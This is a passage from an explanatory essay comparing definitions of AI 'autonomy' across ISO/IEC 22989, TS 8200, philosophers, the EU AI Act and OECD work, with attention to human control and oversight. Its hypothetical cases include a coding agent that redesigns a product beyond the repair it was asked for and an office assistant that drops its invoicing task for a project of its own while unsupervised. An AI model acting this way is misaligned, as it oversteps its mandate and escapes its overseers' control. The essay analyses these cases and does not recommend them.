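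The definitions do not support that picture. SAE's levels describe who does the driving, while the step above full automation concerns who decides what the job is. The robot in the first section, which chose its own projects but could not open doors, would rank low for automation yet be autonomous on the ability reading. The bankrupt company's buoy would rank high for automation because it does its whole job without people, but it would not be autonomous on that reading because it cannot choose another job.

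The scale does have a practical justification. If a machine needs a person at every step, that person has many chances to notice that it is doing something new and stop it. A machine that can pursue a new goal for long without interference can usually also work without help. But this is only a tendency, and an engineer who gave a machine the top rank because it needed no help would ignore the half of the definition that concerns goals.

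The introduction to TS 8200, citing Table 1, states that heteronomous systems, which occupy the lower part of the scale, range "from no external control to direct control". A remote-controlled digger would be at the direct-control end, and a machine that nobody controls would be at the other. But entry 3.1.16 seems to exclude the uncontrolled machine, because it defines a heteronomous system as one that operates under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight.

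The two statements are compatible if "control" has a narrow meaning. A vending machine in a station may run for months without anybody controlling it, while an attendant checks it through the day and could unplug it. The machine is heteronomous because it has some oversight, even though it has no external control. But TS 8200 uses the wider meaning from the first section, which includes monitoring and correction, and without those very little oversight can be left. A machine with no external intervention, control or oversight would be heteronomous under the introduction to TS 8200 but not under the vocabulary.

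The sentence was not a last-minute slip, since it also appears in a draft, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2023), and in an earlier project description on the AI Standards Hub website, which still refers to the draft of ISO/IEC 22989. Most likely, the drafters were using "heteronomous" for every system below the autonomous step, whether or not anyone was constraining it. That usage would be simpler, because every system, including the buoy, would be either autonomous or heteronomous, but the definition would have to change to match it. As the definition stands, a regulator who wants to know whether anybody is overseeing a machine should not rely on the label "heteronomous" in a document that follows TS 8200.

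### Taking control of an automated system

TS 8200, which ISO and IEC published in April 2024, is mainly about how people can take control of a running system. Most of it does not depend on how one reads the definition of autonomy. Its title refers to "automated" systems, following the vocabulary in ISO/IEC 22989.

A control point is a part of the system where someone can apply control, such as a switch, a software function or a radio receiver. The control points that serve a particular purpose make up a span of control. A controller must be authorised to use them. When one controller replaces another, which ISO/IEC call a transfer of control, the old controller releases the control points (disengagement) and the new one takes them over (engagement).

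For example, a harbour crane might unload containers under the control of a scheduling program. Its control points include an emergency stop, a speed setting and a list of containers to move. When the wind rises, a supervisor decides to take over. The program has to release the speed setting, she has to take it, and the crane may confirm that she now has it. This transfer gives her control but does not itself slow the crane. If the program has released control and she wrongly believes it has not, a container may be swinging over the quay with nobody controlling it. Under the specification, designers should therefore plan for uncertainty on both sides during a transfer, and keep the time, energy and complexity of the handover within reasonable limits.

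TS 8200 also distinguishes safety from success. In its example, a system that assesses loan applications blocks one because it wrongly predicts that the customer will not repay. The system has failed to work as specified, but it has not entered an unsafe state. A system can also succeed at its task while operating unsafely. For example, a crane might unload every container on schedule in a wind that makes the work dangerous.

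The specification defines a system as "out of control" if it is in an unsafe state and cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions. This is different from being autonomous. If a storm cuts the crane's radio link, the supervisor may be unable to stop it, but the crane will go on working through the same list. A machine could also be autonomous while every control point worked, if it could change its goal and nobody was using the controls. Good controls therefore do not prove that a machine lacks goal-setting autonomy, but they give people a way to respond if it has it.

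Supervisors also have to know that a response is needed. TS 8200 recommends that designers identify a system's possible states in advance, but acknowledges that they cannot determine all the possible outputs of deep learning, so "unidentified states can always exist". If a system adopted a new goal in an unidentified state, the control room might have no indicator for it, and the supervisor would have to notice it from what the crane did.

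### Two amendments

The subcommittee has been working on two amendments to the vocabulary. The first concerns generative AI, systems that produce new text, images, code and other content. ISO and IEC registered the project in October 2023 and opened a committee ballot on it a year later, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1*. National bodies voted on a full draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), between August and November 2025. The catalogue entry for the European version gives March 2027 as its publication date.

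The draft leaves clause 5.13 and the entries for autonomy, automation and heteronomy unchanged. It adds definitions for terms such as "large language model", "foundation model", "prompt" and "token", but not for agents built on language models, so the coding agent in the test cases would still come under the general 2022 entry for an AI agent.

The draft adds a passage on AI alignment, which it describes as the effort to keep the use and outcomes of AI systems in line with human values, expectations and "human-centric objectives". The passage does not mention autonomy, although a system that replaced its goal with one of its own would obviously concern anyone working on alignment.

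Much less is public about the second amendment. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2* lists it as a new project registered on 26 October 2025, without stating its subject. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, shows that the amendment belongs to SC 42's working group on foundational standards and that a parallel European project began in December 2025. The amendment could change the definition of autonomy, but neither listing suggests that it will. The SC 42 business plan for 2025 gives the same working group the ongoing task of monitoring terminology and mentions a possible revision of its existing standards within three years or more.

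### The four test cases

One can classify a system under the vocabulary by checking whether it could change its goal or domain by itself, and then whether any outside party constrains it while it runs.

| System | Could it change its goal or domain? | Is it under outside constraint? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes, when someone is at home | Automated and heteronomous |
| Driverless taxi | No | Yes, from the control room | Automated and heteronomous |
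| Loitering munition | No | Only if the crew can still stop it | Automated, and possibly neither autonomous nor heteronomous |
| Coding agent | Perhaps | Not in practice while the developer is away | Automated, and possibly autonomous |

The thermostat works towards 20 degrees and cannot choose 21. Anyone at home can turn the dial, which makes it heteronomous. If the family goes abroad for a year and leaves it running, nobody is there to intervene, control it or oversee it, which puts it in the bottom row of the truth table with the buoy. It is automated in both cases. Under a literal reading of the vocabulary, it is also an AI agent, since it senses the temperature, responds, and acts to reach its goal. It may even be an AI system, because it produces decisions for an objective that a person set. This suggests that the entries for those terms are very broad, but meeting them does not make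 the thermostat autonomous, because it still cannot change its goal.

Under ISO/IEC 22989, the taxi is automated because it drives without human intervention under specified conditions, and heteronomous because control-room staff oversee it. Waymo would call a car like this "fully autonomous", but under the standard it would not be autonomous even if the control room were empty, because it could not change its goal or domain.

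The loitering munition chooses which radar to attack, which was enough to make it autonomous under the American, ICRC and UN definitions but is not enough under the vocabulary. Attacking a particular radar is a way of carrying out the job its crew gave it, and the munition cannot decide to attack something else or patrol another area. It is heteronomous if the crew can watch it and call off an attack, but the test case doesn't specify whether they can. If they lose all contact at launch, no outside party constrains it, so it is neither autonomous nor heteronomous, like an abandoned buoy.

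The coding agent is the only serious candidate for autonomy. It changed its goal only if it stopped working on the test to pursue a project of its own, not if the redesign was a necessary repair or the agent misread the request. Whether it changed its domain is harder to judge, because the developer asked for one repair but gave the agent permission to edit every file. The intended domain could be the single test or the whole project. If it was only the test, the redesign may have gone outside the domain even if the agent was still trying to help.

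Suppose the agent did drop the test for its own project. It is autonomous on the ability reading because it needed nobody's help or approval. On the circumstances reading, it is autonomous until the developer comes back to her desk, because oversight here means actually watching. However, she could stop the agent at any time, and if that unused power counts as a constraint, the agent is not autonomous on this reading.

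Even the innocent explanations do not rule out autonomy, because the definition concerns what a system can do. An agent that redesigned the product for the sake of the test might still be able to abandon its task at another time. Someone would have to observe the agent across many tasks and conditions to find out.

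## 2022 to 2026: objections to the ISO definition and proposed repairs

Some engineers think ISO/IEC 22989 requires too much of an autonomous machine, because hardly anyone wants to build one that can replace its own goal. Some philosophers think it requires too little, since a machine could replace its goal without governing itself. Others would stop calling machines autonomous at all.

### When the goal comes from outside

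Five years before ISO/IEC published its definition, a much-quoted one came from an expert forum that advised the German federal government and was led by acatech, Germany's academy of science and engineering. The forum's final report, Hightech-Forum's *Fachforum Autonome Systeme* (2017), defines a system as autonomous if it can reach a given goal by itself and adapt to the situation, without human control or detailed programming. bidt lists this definition, with NIST's ALFUS framework, among those that conflict with the ISO/IEC wording.

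Suppose a team sends a robot into a disused nuclear plant to close a valve. The stairs have collapsed, so the robot finds another way down. It is autonomous by the forum's definition, but only automated in the ISO/IEC vocabulary. The forum also wanted people to be able to take back control at any time, so it regarded autonomy as compatible with outside control.

The engineers' usage makes sense given its history. According to *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026), it developed against a background of conveyor belts and robot assembly lines, where people specified both the goal and the means in detail. A machine that could choose its own means was an advance. Recent writing on AI agents mostly keeps this meaning. For example, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes autonomy as the ability to operate without human intervention or guidance.

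The best reply is that ISO/IEC already have a word for the valve robot, "automated". If "autonomous" meant the same thing, the vocabulary would have no word for a machine that could replace its goal.

But the forum used "automated" more narrowly, for systems that follow a given sequence of actions and cannot change it. A car wash is automated in this sense, but the valve robot is not. ISO/IEC's "automated" covers both, so it loses a distinction that would matter to anyone buying a robot. Adding a term such as "adaptive automation" could restore the distinction.

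Rasmus Adler, an engineer at the Fraunhofer research institute IESE, would not accept "automated system" in any case. He argues that people can automate a task, but not the machine that performs it. This is a fair point about grammar, though few readers will misunderstand "automated taxi". In *Autonomous System Design Session* (2023), Adler also calls the ISO/IEC definition questionable because "deviations from human intentions are generally undesired". This makes the definition awkward for engineers who design "autonomous systems", since most of them hope never to build the kind of machine that ISO/IEC 22989 calls autonomous. It doesn't show that the definition is wrong, because people also need words for things they don't want.

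Under Adler's own definition, an autonomous system has a complex mission and the flexibility to fulfil it, keeps operating with little human involvement, and behaves in ways that people can hardly interpret. His example of a useful application is a smart power grid, which has to match supply and demand faster than people could. The definition does not require the grid to choose its own goal.

### A category that may be empty

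In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (2025), Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore argue that current AI systems lack genuine autonomy, partly because they work within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". If the paper is right about those boundaries, it may be that no current system meets the ISO/IEC definition, or that only systems able to change their domain of use do.

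It is also hard to see who would want to fill it. In *Normgiving Technology?* (2024), the philosopher Bruno Gransche imagines a car that announces, "I don't want to go to Munich today", because it would rather rev its engine and enjoy the vibration. He concludes that such a car would be useless.

*Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* discusses systems whose functionality evolves, and notes that they may change their goals. But its example is a drone that reacts to obstacles on the way to its destination. The drone changes its path but not its destination, so it need not be autonomous in the ISO/IEC sense.

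An empty category is a defect if the purpose is to sort existing machines. For example, if a transport authority asked taxi companies to list their autonomous vehicles, they would have none to list. But an empty category can also mark a limit. Adewumi and colleagues use the top of Zeigler's scale as a line that developers should not cross. Such a ban is easiest to introduce while the category is still empty, because nobody has to dismantle an existing system. Gransche, borrowing from the philosopher Hans Blumenberg, adds that people can use concepts to prepare for things that do not yet exist, whether to bring them about or to prevent them.

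A limit is useful only if people can tell when someone has crossed it. The ISO/IEC definition depends on what a machine is capable of and on which of its goals count, so a developer could cross a limit based on it without anyone noticing, including the developer. People also can't be sure from the definition alone that no current system qualifies, because only tests can show whether current systems change their goals. This uncertainty seems a more serious defect than a lack of qualifying systems.

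### Two cars that will not go to Munich

Gransche mainly objects that no machine governs itself, whatever it does with its goals. On his account, autonomous people give themselves the law they live under, but they do not have to invent it. A woman who grew up with a rule against lying can adopt it as her own, reject it, or accept it but make an exception for herself this once. According to Gransche, no robot could judge that a rule is valid for all robots, including itself, and then decide not to follow it in a particular case.

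He considers machines heteronomous because their rules come from their designers, and he does not think learning changes this. Navigation software might learn to prefer scenic routes to fast ones, but it would do so by following learning rules that somebody else had set.

Defenders of machine autonomy point out that human motives also come from outside. Gransche accepts this but replies that people can refuse to act on any influence, even if they rarely do. The disagreement is therefore about whether anything in a machine could count as refusing. He gives less argument on this point, saying that nobody can ascribe a will to any machine that exists or is under development and setting aside whether a later one might have something like it.

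Someone who doesn't share this view can still think the ISO/IEC definition is too broad. Suppose two cars drop the trip to Munich. The first has somehow weighed the trip against other things it could do and rejected it. The second has software that adopts a random goal every morning, which today is revving the engine. Both cars replaced their goal without outside intervention, control or oversight, so both seem to be autonomous under ISO/IEC 22989. But the second car doesn't govern itself, because its goals are set by chance.

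A defender of the definition could answer that the second car never changed its real goal, which was always to do whatever the draw said. By the same reasoning, a garden robot keeps one goal when it switches from mowing to clearing snow. But the robot's makers planned both jobs, whereas the car could assemble its goals from random words and end up with one nobody had foreseen, such as counting the chairs in Lisbon. And if "do whatever the draw says" is a single unchanging goal, then so is "do whatever I think best", which would mean that people never change goals either.

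It would be better to accept the counterexample but deny that it matters much. ISO/IEC wrote their vocabulary for people who build, buy and supervise AI systems. A fleet manager has the same problem with both cars, because either may stop carrying passengers and nobody outside the car controls whether it does. The definition identifies this loss of control quite well, but it is a poor account of self-government, which the word "autonomy" suggests it is meant to describe.

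ISO/IEC could exclude the random car by adopting Luck and d'Inverno's condition that an autonomous agent's goals must have a motivation behind them. That would not satisfy Gransche, who would see a programmed motivation as another rule imposed from outside.

Other philosophers distinguish autonomy from automaticity less sharply. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports the complaint that engineers confuse the two, but concludes that the boundary is fluid. Gransche himself allows for intermediate cases by distinguishing operational autonomy (choosing the means), strategic autonomy (choosing the way to reach a goal) and normative autonomy (choosing or rejecting the goal itself). An autopilot that keeps to a set route has operational autonomy, and one that also selects the route has strategic autonomy. He considers only normative autonomy to be autonomy in the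 literal sense. Unlike most technical definitions, the ISO/IEC definition concerns choices at this level.

### Should the word go?

Gransche considers "autonomous machine" a metaphor. "Autonomous" first described states that made their own laws, and Kant influentially applied it to persons before engineers applied it to machines. Gransche therefore does not claim that the philosophical meaning is the correct one, since someone could always point to an earlier meaning.

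He worries that people who get used to the metaphor of autonomous robots may start to think of human autonomy as rule-following and optimisation. Companies can also use it to present a machine's choices as its own, which draws attention away from whoever wrote its rules.

Helen Smith, Kerstin Eder and Jonathan Ives, who work on trustworthy autonomous systems, want to retire the term "autonomous". *Hasta la vista baby*, the TAS Functionality Node's summary of their 2023 paper, gives their example, the T-800 killer robot from the *Terminator* films. They deny that it is autonomous because another agent sets its overall goals and limits, even though it adapts to new situations and its abilities develop. They also argue that calling a system autonomous treats it as a moral agent, which people could hold responsible for bad decisions. They say this makes no sense for a computer, which nobody can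 fine or imprison, and that responsibility should stay with the people who design, develop and operate the system.

*Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025), an article from the University of Cape Town, argues that people should call machines "independent" rather than "autonomous", because autonomy requires self-legislation, moral responsibility and free will, and machines have none of these. For example, a care robot in a nursing home can remind a resident to take her tablets without anyone's help, but it cannot consider whether reminding her is right.

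"Independent" describes the care robot well and is close to what "operational independence" means here, but it works less well as a replacement for the ISO/IEC term. If the robot stopped giving reminders and took up a project of its own, it would be independent both before and after, so people would need another word for the change.

The argument from responsibility is also weaker than it looks. A dog chooses what to chase, yet its owner may have to pay for the damage, so people can accept that something sets its own goals without excusing those in charge of it. Smith, Eder and Ives also already get much of what they want from the ISO/IEC definition. Under ISO/IEC 22989, neither the T-800 as they describe it nor a driverless taxi would be autonomous, so a company that followed the standard could not blame an accident on its taxi's "autonomy".

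SAE deprecated "autonomous" for cars, but Waymo still advertises "fully autonomous" ones. Gransche thinks calls to avoid such terms, or to put them in quotation marks, are unlikely to succeed because the terms are now so common. The remaining option is to define the word better.

### Long sequences of action

Gipiškis and colleagues, in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, quote the ISO/IEC definition but adopt a different one, under which an AI system is autonomous if it can take many actions in a row in a complex setting and does not *need* people to supervise or correct it. By this definition, a warehouse robot is no less autonomous because a guard stands by with a stop button she never presses, provided the robot would work equally well without her.

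They take most of their scale from earlier research. It has six levels, which depend on five properties.

| Level | Same input always gives same output | Supervisor can see how it works | Learns while operating | Adjusts its inputs with others' help | Modifies or copies itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: deterministic | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2: non-transparent | Yes | No | No | No | No |
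| 3: indeterministic | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4: adaptable | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 5: cooperative | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6: autopoietic (self-producing) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The thermostat belongs at level 1, and so, apparently, does the loitering munition, which compares signals with a library. The driverless taxi fits level 2 if its software is opaque but always responds to the same input in the same way. The coding agent doesn't fit any level. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, which rules out level 2, and they are too hard to see into for level 3 and above, where a supervisor must be able to see into the system. That requirement may be a mistake, because Gipiškis and colleagues also say that systems at higher levels have all the risks of those lower down.

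Supervision has a separate scale, which uses the six degrees of automation in ISO/IEC 22989, from "no automation" to "full automation". The supervisor can be a person, a weaker AI system or a rule-based program. Keeping the two scales separate is sensible, because a machine's capability doesn't determine how closely it is supervised.

This definition does not leave the category empty. Gipiškis and colleagues name existing products, such as Auto-GPT and the coding agent Devin, that developers have built from general-purpose models. Because adequate controls are lacking, they recommend that providers advise against, or even forbid, using their models to build highly autonomous systems, a step providers could take now.

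The five properties leave out a system's goals, which are part of the ISO/IEC definition. A program that picks its next goal at random and one that picks a random shade of blue for a chart could therefore both be at level 3. This definition fixes the mismatch with common usage but loses the distinction that made the ISO/IEC definition unusual.

### Who can withdraw the mandate?

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) defines a machine as autonomous when no one holds a mandate over it, regardless of how capable it is or where its goals came from. A mandate is a record of what an agent may do on behalf of a person, the principal, who can revoke it. If *J* is the mandate at a given time, the agent is autonomous when *J* = ∅, meaning that there is no mandate, and delegated when *J* ≠ ∅.

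An owner who can only switch an agent off does not hold a mandate. Revoking a mandate ends the agent's authority to act for the principal without necessarily shutting it down, and different people may have these two powers. For example, a software company might run an agent whose mandate belongs to a customer. The customer is responsible for what the agent does while the mandate lasts, and the current owner is responsible if there is no mandate. Calling a machine autonomous therefore does not make it responsible for its own actions, as Smith, Eder and Ives feared it would.

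Before applying this test, Ferreira asks whether the system is an agent. An agent must have standing intentions, perceive its situation, weigh what is significant, select its behaviour within constraints and revise it after feedback. The thermostat does not meet these conditions, but its setting is still a minimal mandate, because the person who turned the dial gave it a task and can cancel it. Ferreira would therefore call it a "delegated system" and not a delegated agent. The munition is probably also a delegated system, since it matches signals and does not weigh what matters. The car that draws its goals at random would not meet the conditions either, so it could not be an autonomous agent.

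Ferreira classifies a car as delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, even though people commonly call such a car autonomous. The driverless taxi is therefore delegated, assuming it counts as an agent.

The table compares this criterion with the ISO/IEC definition for systems that meet Ferreira's minimum. "Self-generated" means the system can replace its goal with one of its own.

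| | Someone retains authority | Nobody retains authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal fixed** | Driverless taxi. ISO/IEC: not autonomous. Ferreira: not autonomous. | Game program that plays against itself. ISO/IEC: not autonomous. Ferreira: autonomous. |
| **Goal self-generated** | Office assistant that invents its own projects but must obey its employer. ISO/IEC: autonomous, at least while nobody is overseeing it. Ferreira: not autonomous. | The same assistant after its employer gives up all authority. ISO/IEC: autonomous, if nobody else oversees it. Ferreira: autonomous. |

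The definitions classify the taxi and the released assistant the same way, but differ on the other two systems. Ferreira gives the game program as an example of an autonomous agent. It has only one goal, winning, and under the ISO/IEC vocabulary it would be automated, not autonomous. The example is also doubtful under Ferreira's definition. If a researcher gave the program its goal and kept the authority to override it, the researcher looks like a principal and the program is delegated. A program whose maker had released it and given up all authority over it would be a clearer example.

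The assistant matters more in practice. Suppose it is assigned to process invoices, but one night it stops and redesigns the company's catalogue instead. Its employer could have forbidden this but was asleep. The assistant changed its goal with nobody controlling or overseeing it, so it was autonomous under either reading of the ISO/IEC definition. Ferreira would still call it delegated, because the employer never gave up the mandate. If the employer had been watching, the two definitions would disagree only if the ISO/IEC definition is read as being about what the assistant is able to do.

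People can also retain authority over a machine that they cannot control. For example, the crew of a weapon sophisticated enough to count as an agent might lose radio contact with it after launch. The weapon would then be a delegated agent that nobody could stop. If the crew withdrew its authorisation in the logbook while the weapon flew on towards its target, the weapon would lose its mandate and so apparently become autonomous, although nothing about the weapon itself had changed. Finding out whether people can still stop a machine therefore requires examining its controls as well as its mandate.

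The coding agent is a delegated agent whatever its reasons for redesigning the product, because the developer gave it the task and can withdraw it. Ferreira describes such departures as "agency loss", which is the value of the best behaviour the mandate allows minus the value of what the agent did, both measured under the mandate. If repairing the test were worth 10 to the developer and the redesign 2, the loss would be 8. The formula applies only to behaviour within the agent's authority, so if permission to edit every file did not authorise a redesign, the agent committed a violation rather than causing agency loss.

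Ferreira requires an agent to prefer the smallest change that would do the job adequately. If three lines of code would have repaired the test, the redesign was a failure of delegation, even if the agent meant well and the test now passes.

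## 2019 to 2026: degrees of autonomy in AI law

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy". The phrase comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that agree on common policies. An email spam filter is autonomous enough to be covered.

### From the OECD to the AI Act

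OECD countries adopted AI principles in May 2019. The principles defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives", and added that AI systems are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. The countries revised this wording in 2023, for reasons given in *Updates to the OECD's definition of an AI system explained*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website.

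The OECD's revision removed "human-defined" from its description of objectives, which can now be explicit, as when a developer programs them, or implicit. For example, a self-driving system programmed to obey traffic rules serves the objective of protecting lives, even though that objective is not itself programmed. ChatGPT acquired its objectives partly by imitating human writing and partly from human feedback. The OECD also meant to include systems that can learn new objectives. This ability comes close to goal-setting autonomy, but the OECD discusses it under objectives, not autonomy. ISO/IEC's definition of an AI system still refers to "human-defined objectives".

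The OECD also rewrote the sentence about autonomy to say that AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy, because readers might have thought the old wording described a single system whose autonomy rose and fell over time. In a 2024 explanatory memorandum, the OECD describes autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement after people have delegated work to it.

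EU lawmakers adopted most of the OECD's revised definition but kept the older phrase. Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The OECD worried that readers would take this to mean that a single system's autonomy varies. That reading could fit a coding agent whose user keeps changing its permissions, but the European Commission, like the OECD, treats the levels as differences between systems in its guidelines on the definition.

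### A low minimum

Recital 12, a paragraph in the Act's preamble that helps courts interpret Article 3(1), says the phrase means that AI systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and can operate without human intervention. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* add detail. The Commission published them in February 2025 and formally adopted them in July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

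The Commission describes a range from systems whose every function people operate by hand to systems that work "fully autonomously", without any human involvement. Only systems designed to run solely under manual control have too little autonomy to count as AI systems. A system can depend on people for all its input and still qualify, as long as nobody manually controls or exactly specifies its output. For example, a doctor might enter a patient's symptoms and blood results into a program that suggests a diagnosis. Although the program runs only when she presses a key, and she decides what happens next, it has some autonomy because she did not choose the diagnosis.

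A pocket calculator arguably passes this test too. The Commission refers to "some reasonable degree" of independence, which might exclude the calculator, but does not explain what is reasonable. Calculators and ordinary spreadsheets stay outside the Act mainly because it separately requires an AI system to infer from its input how to generate its output. Recital 12 excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The Commission adds that a system's autonomy comes from its capacity to infer. If so, the autonomy requirement can exclude almost nothing that meets the inference requirement.

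Under Article 3(1), an AI system "may" adapt after deployment but does not have to, so a car whose driving skills stay fixed between updates can qualify. The definition also applies regardless of who chose the system's goal. Autonomy in the Act therefore means operational independence, which is a matter of degree. The level above the minimum still matters somewhat in practice, because the Commission expects providers to consider it when they plan human oversight.

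The Act has terms for the two things that a system must be able to change under the ISO/IEC definition. It distinguishes a system's objectives from its "intended purpose", which is the use its provider intends. In the Commission's example, a company's virtual assistant has the objective of answering questions about documents accurately, while its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks. If the assistant began working for other departments without being told to, it would be acting outside its intended purpose and might count as autonomous under the ISO/IEC definition, but its level of autonomy under the Act would not change.

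### Reading the ISO/IEC meaning into the Act

The ISO/IEC definition of autonomy is the ability to change one's own goal or intended domain of use without outside control. A system either meets this definition or doesn't, whereas Article 3(1) of the AI Act refers to levels of autonomy. If the Act used "autonomy" in the ISO/IEC sense, an AI system would need at least some of this ability. Setting the lowest level at zero would avoid that result, but the autonomy requirement would then exclude nothing, and the Commission treats autonomy as a necessary condition.

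Most of the systems the Act was written for would fall outside it. A program that ranks job applicants cannot change its own goals, and neither can the Commission's examples of AI systems, such as spam filters, fraud detectors and software that reads medical scans. The Act's prohibitions would also cover fewer systems, because they too apply to AI systems. A government could run the kind of social scoring program the Act bans, as long as the program could not change its own goals.

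Even a machine that could replace its goal might fall outside the Act, because Article 3(1) covers systems *designed* to operate with autonomy. If a coding agent acquired the ability by accident during training, its makers did not design it that way. The Act's rules for systems would then cover only machines whose makers had deliberately given them the power to choose new goals, and there may be none on the market. Its separate rules for general-purpose AI models would mostly still apply, since those cover models, not systems.

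The result is even stranger if a machine counts as autonomous only while nobody oversees it. For example, a hospital might have a scheduling system that is built to take on new jobs by itself and that the Act classes as high-risk. The Act requires human oversight of such systems, so the hospital assigns a nurse to watch it. While she watches, the system is not autonomous and so is not an AI system under the Act, which means the oversight duty applies only when she is not watching.

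Courts are unlikely to read the Act this way, given recital 12. In its guidelines, the European Commission cites ISO/IEC 22989 only to say that its own understanding of "inference" does not contradict the standard's. It does not mention the standard's entry for autonomy.

### Two official European meanings

The mismatch causes practical trouble because Europe has officially adopted both meanings. CEN, one of the European standards bodies, approved ISO/IEC 22989 on 26 June 2023 "without any modification". The national standards organisations of 34 countries, including Britain and Türkiye, then had to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards by December. CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, also run the joint committee that writes standards to support the AI Act.

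After reviewing one of these supporting standards, the European Commission can have a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. This gives the standard a presumption of conformity, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, which means authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

Suppose a firm that sells hiring software writes in its manual that the product "has no autonomy". The statement is correct under the European edition of ISO/IEC 22989, but a customer's lawyer who knows only the EU AI Act might conclude from it that the product is not an AI system and that the customer has no duties under the Act.

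The first finished standard, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), better known as EN 18286, seems to stay close to the Act. It covers quality management for companies that provide AI systems. The October 2025 draft has no normative references (other documents that must be applied with it), so it does not automatically include the ISO/IEC definition of autonomy. It also lists "AI system" among its terms relating to the AI Act, which suggests that it uses the legal definition, including the legal sense of autonomy. The draft still uses some ISO vocabulary, since it adapts its definition of "life cycle" from an international systems engineering standard.

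Most of the other standards are late. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced exceptional measures to make the key ones available by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 in July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* describes it as the first harmonised standard for managing the quality of high-risk AI systems.

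In July 2026, *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, still listed the standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity as under development. The definition of autonomy matters most in the human oversight standard, because a provider who used the ISO/IEC sense could decide that an ordinary diagnostic program had no autonomy and needed little supervision, even if it produced thousands of results a day that no doctor had checked.

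The drafters have time to prevent this because the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). A note stating that "autonomy" has the meaning in recital 12 would probably be enough. People outside the committee may find such choices hard to follow. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards bodies do this work.

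### Machines that are autonomous only when safe

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 uses the word in a third way. It defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with an "autonomous mode", in which "all the essential safety functions" are ensured where it travels and works, without permanent interaction by an operator. A robot tractor that ploughs a field while the farmer occasionally looks at a screen would qualify. This is operational independence again, because the farmer chooses the field and the job, but the definition also requires the safety functions to work without constant supervision.

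bidt objects that a machine would stop being autonomous as soon as one essential safety function was no longer guaranteed. If the tractor's obstacle sensor failed and it ploughed on towards a footpath, it would lose the label "autonomous" at the moment when nobody was in control of it. It would be more intuitive, bidt says, if the tractor only stopped being "safe".

"Ensured" could be read as describing how the manufacturer designed the mode, not how the machine is working at a given moment. SAE treats its levels of driving automation the same way. A broken sensor would then not affect the tractor's status. But a tractor with a badly designed sensor would never have been autonomous mobile machinery, and its manufacturer could try to argue that the rules for such machinery did not apply. It would be better to define the autonomous mode by the operator's absence and require the safety functions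 separately.

### The autonomy of a model

The AI Act also refers to a "level of autonomy" in Annex XIII, which lists criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk. Developers can build general-purpose models, such as large language models, into many different products. The criteria include the computing power used in training, the number of users, and the model's capabilities, including its level of autonomy and the tools it can use. Under Annex XIII, a higher level of autonomy counts towards stricter duties, whereas under Article 3(1) it matters only whether a system has some autonomy.

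It is harder to say what the level of autonomy measures. Recital 12 explains autonomy for AI systems, but a model is only part of a system. Qu and colleagues found that how often a model oversteps its authority depends heavily on the product around it. An assessor could measure how long a model can work without help under generous permissions, but this would measure ability more than independence. Annex XIII also does not distinguish a model that is good at finishing assigned work from one that tends to start work of its own, although the second would pose a different kind of risk.

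Jego (2026) makes a similar complaint about the wider field in *Mind the Gap*. He compared eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks, including the AI Act and the OECD's principles, and found that legal definitions confuse what a model can do with how developers have built an agent around it. He also criticises the definitions for treating autonomy as a single quantity. This does little harm in Article 3(1), where almost any amount of autonomy is enough, but the criticism is stronger for Annex XIII, where the amount is supposed to matter.

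### Autonomy and agency at the OECD

The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a working paper published in February 2026, distinguishes goal-setting from autonomy. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, the paper uses "autonomy" for acting without direct human involvement and "agency" for formulating goals independently, reasoning over the long term and adapting strategy. Under these definitions, a thermostat can have autonomy without agency.

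A machine that dropped its task for a project of its own would therefore show what the OECD calls agency and ISO/IEC calls autonomy. The OECD's choice fits ordinary usage better and would spare lawyers the confusion over the hiring software. Oddly, though, it allows an AI agent to lack agency, because an agent needs only "a degree of autonomy" in pursuing specific goals, according to *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the OECD's summary of the paper.

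The paper also divides autonomy of action into four levels. At the first level, the system only recommends. At the second, it acts if a person approves. At the third, it acts unless a person stops it, and at the fourth, it acts without any human involvement. This is a shorter version of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels.

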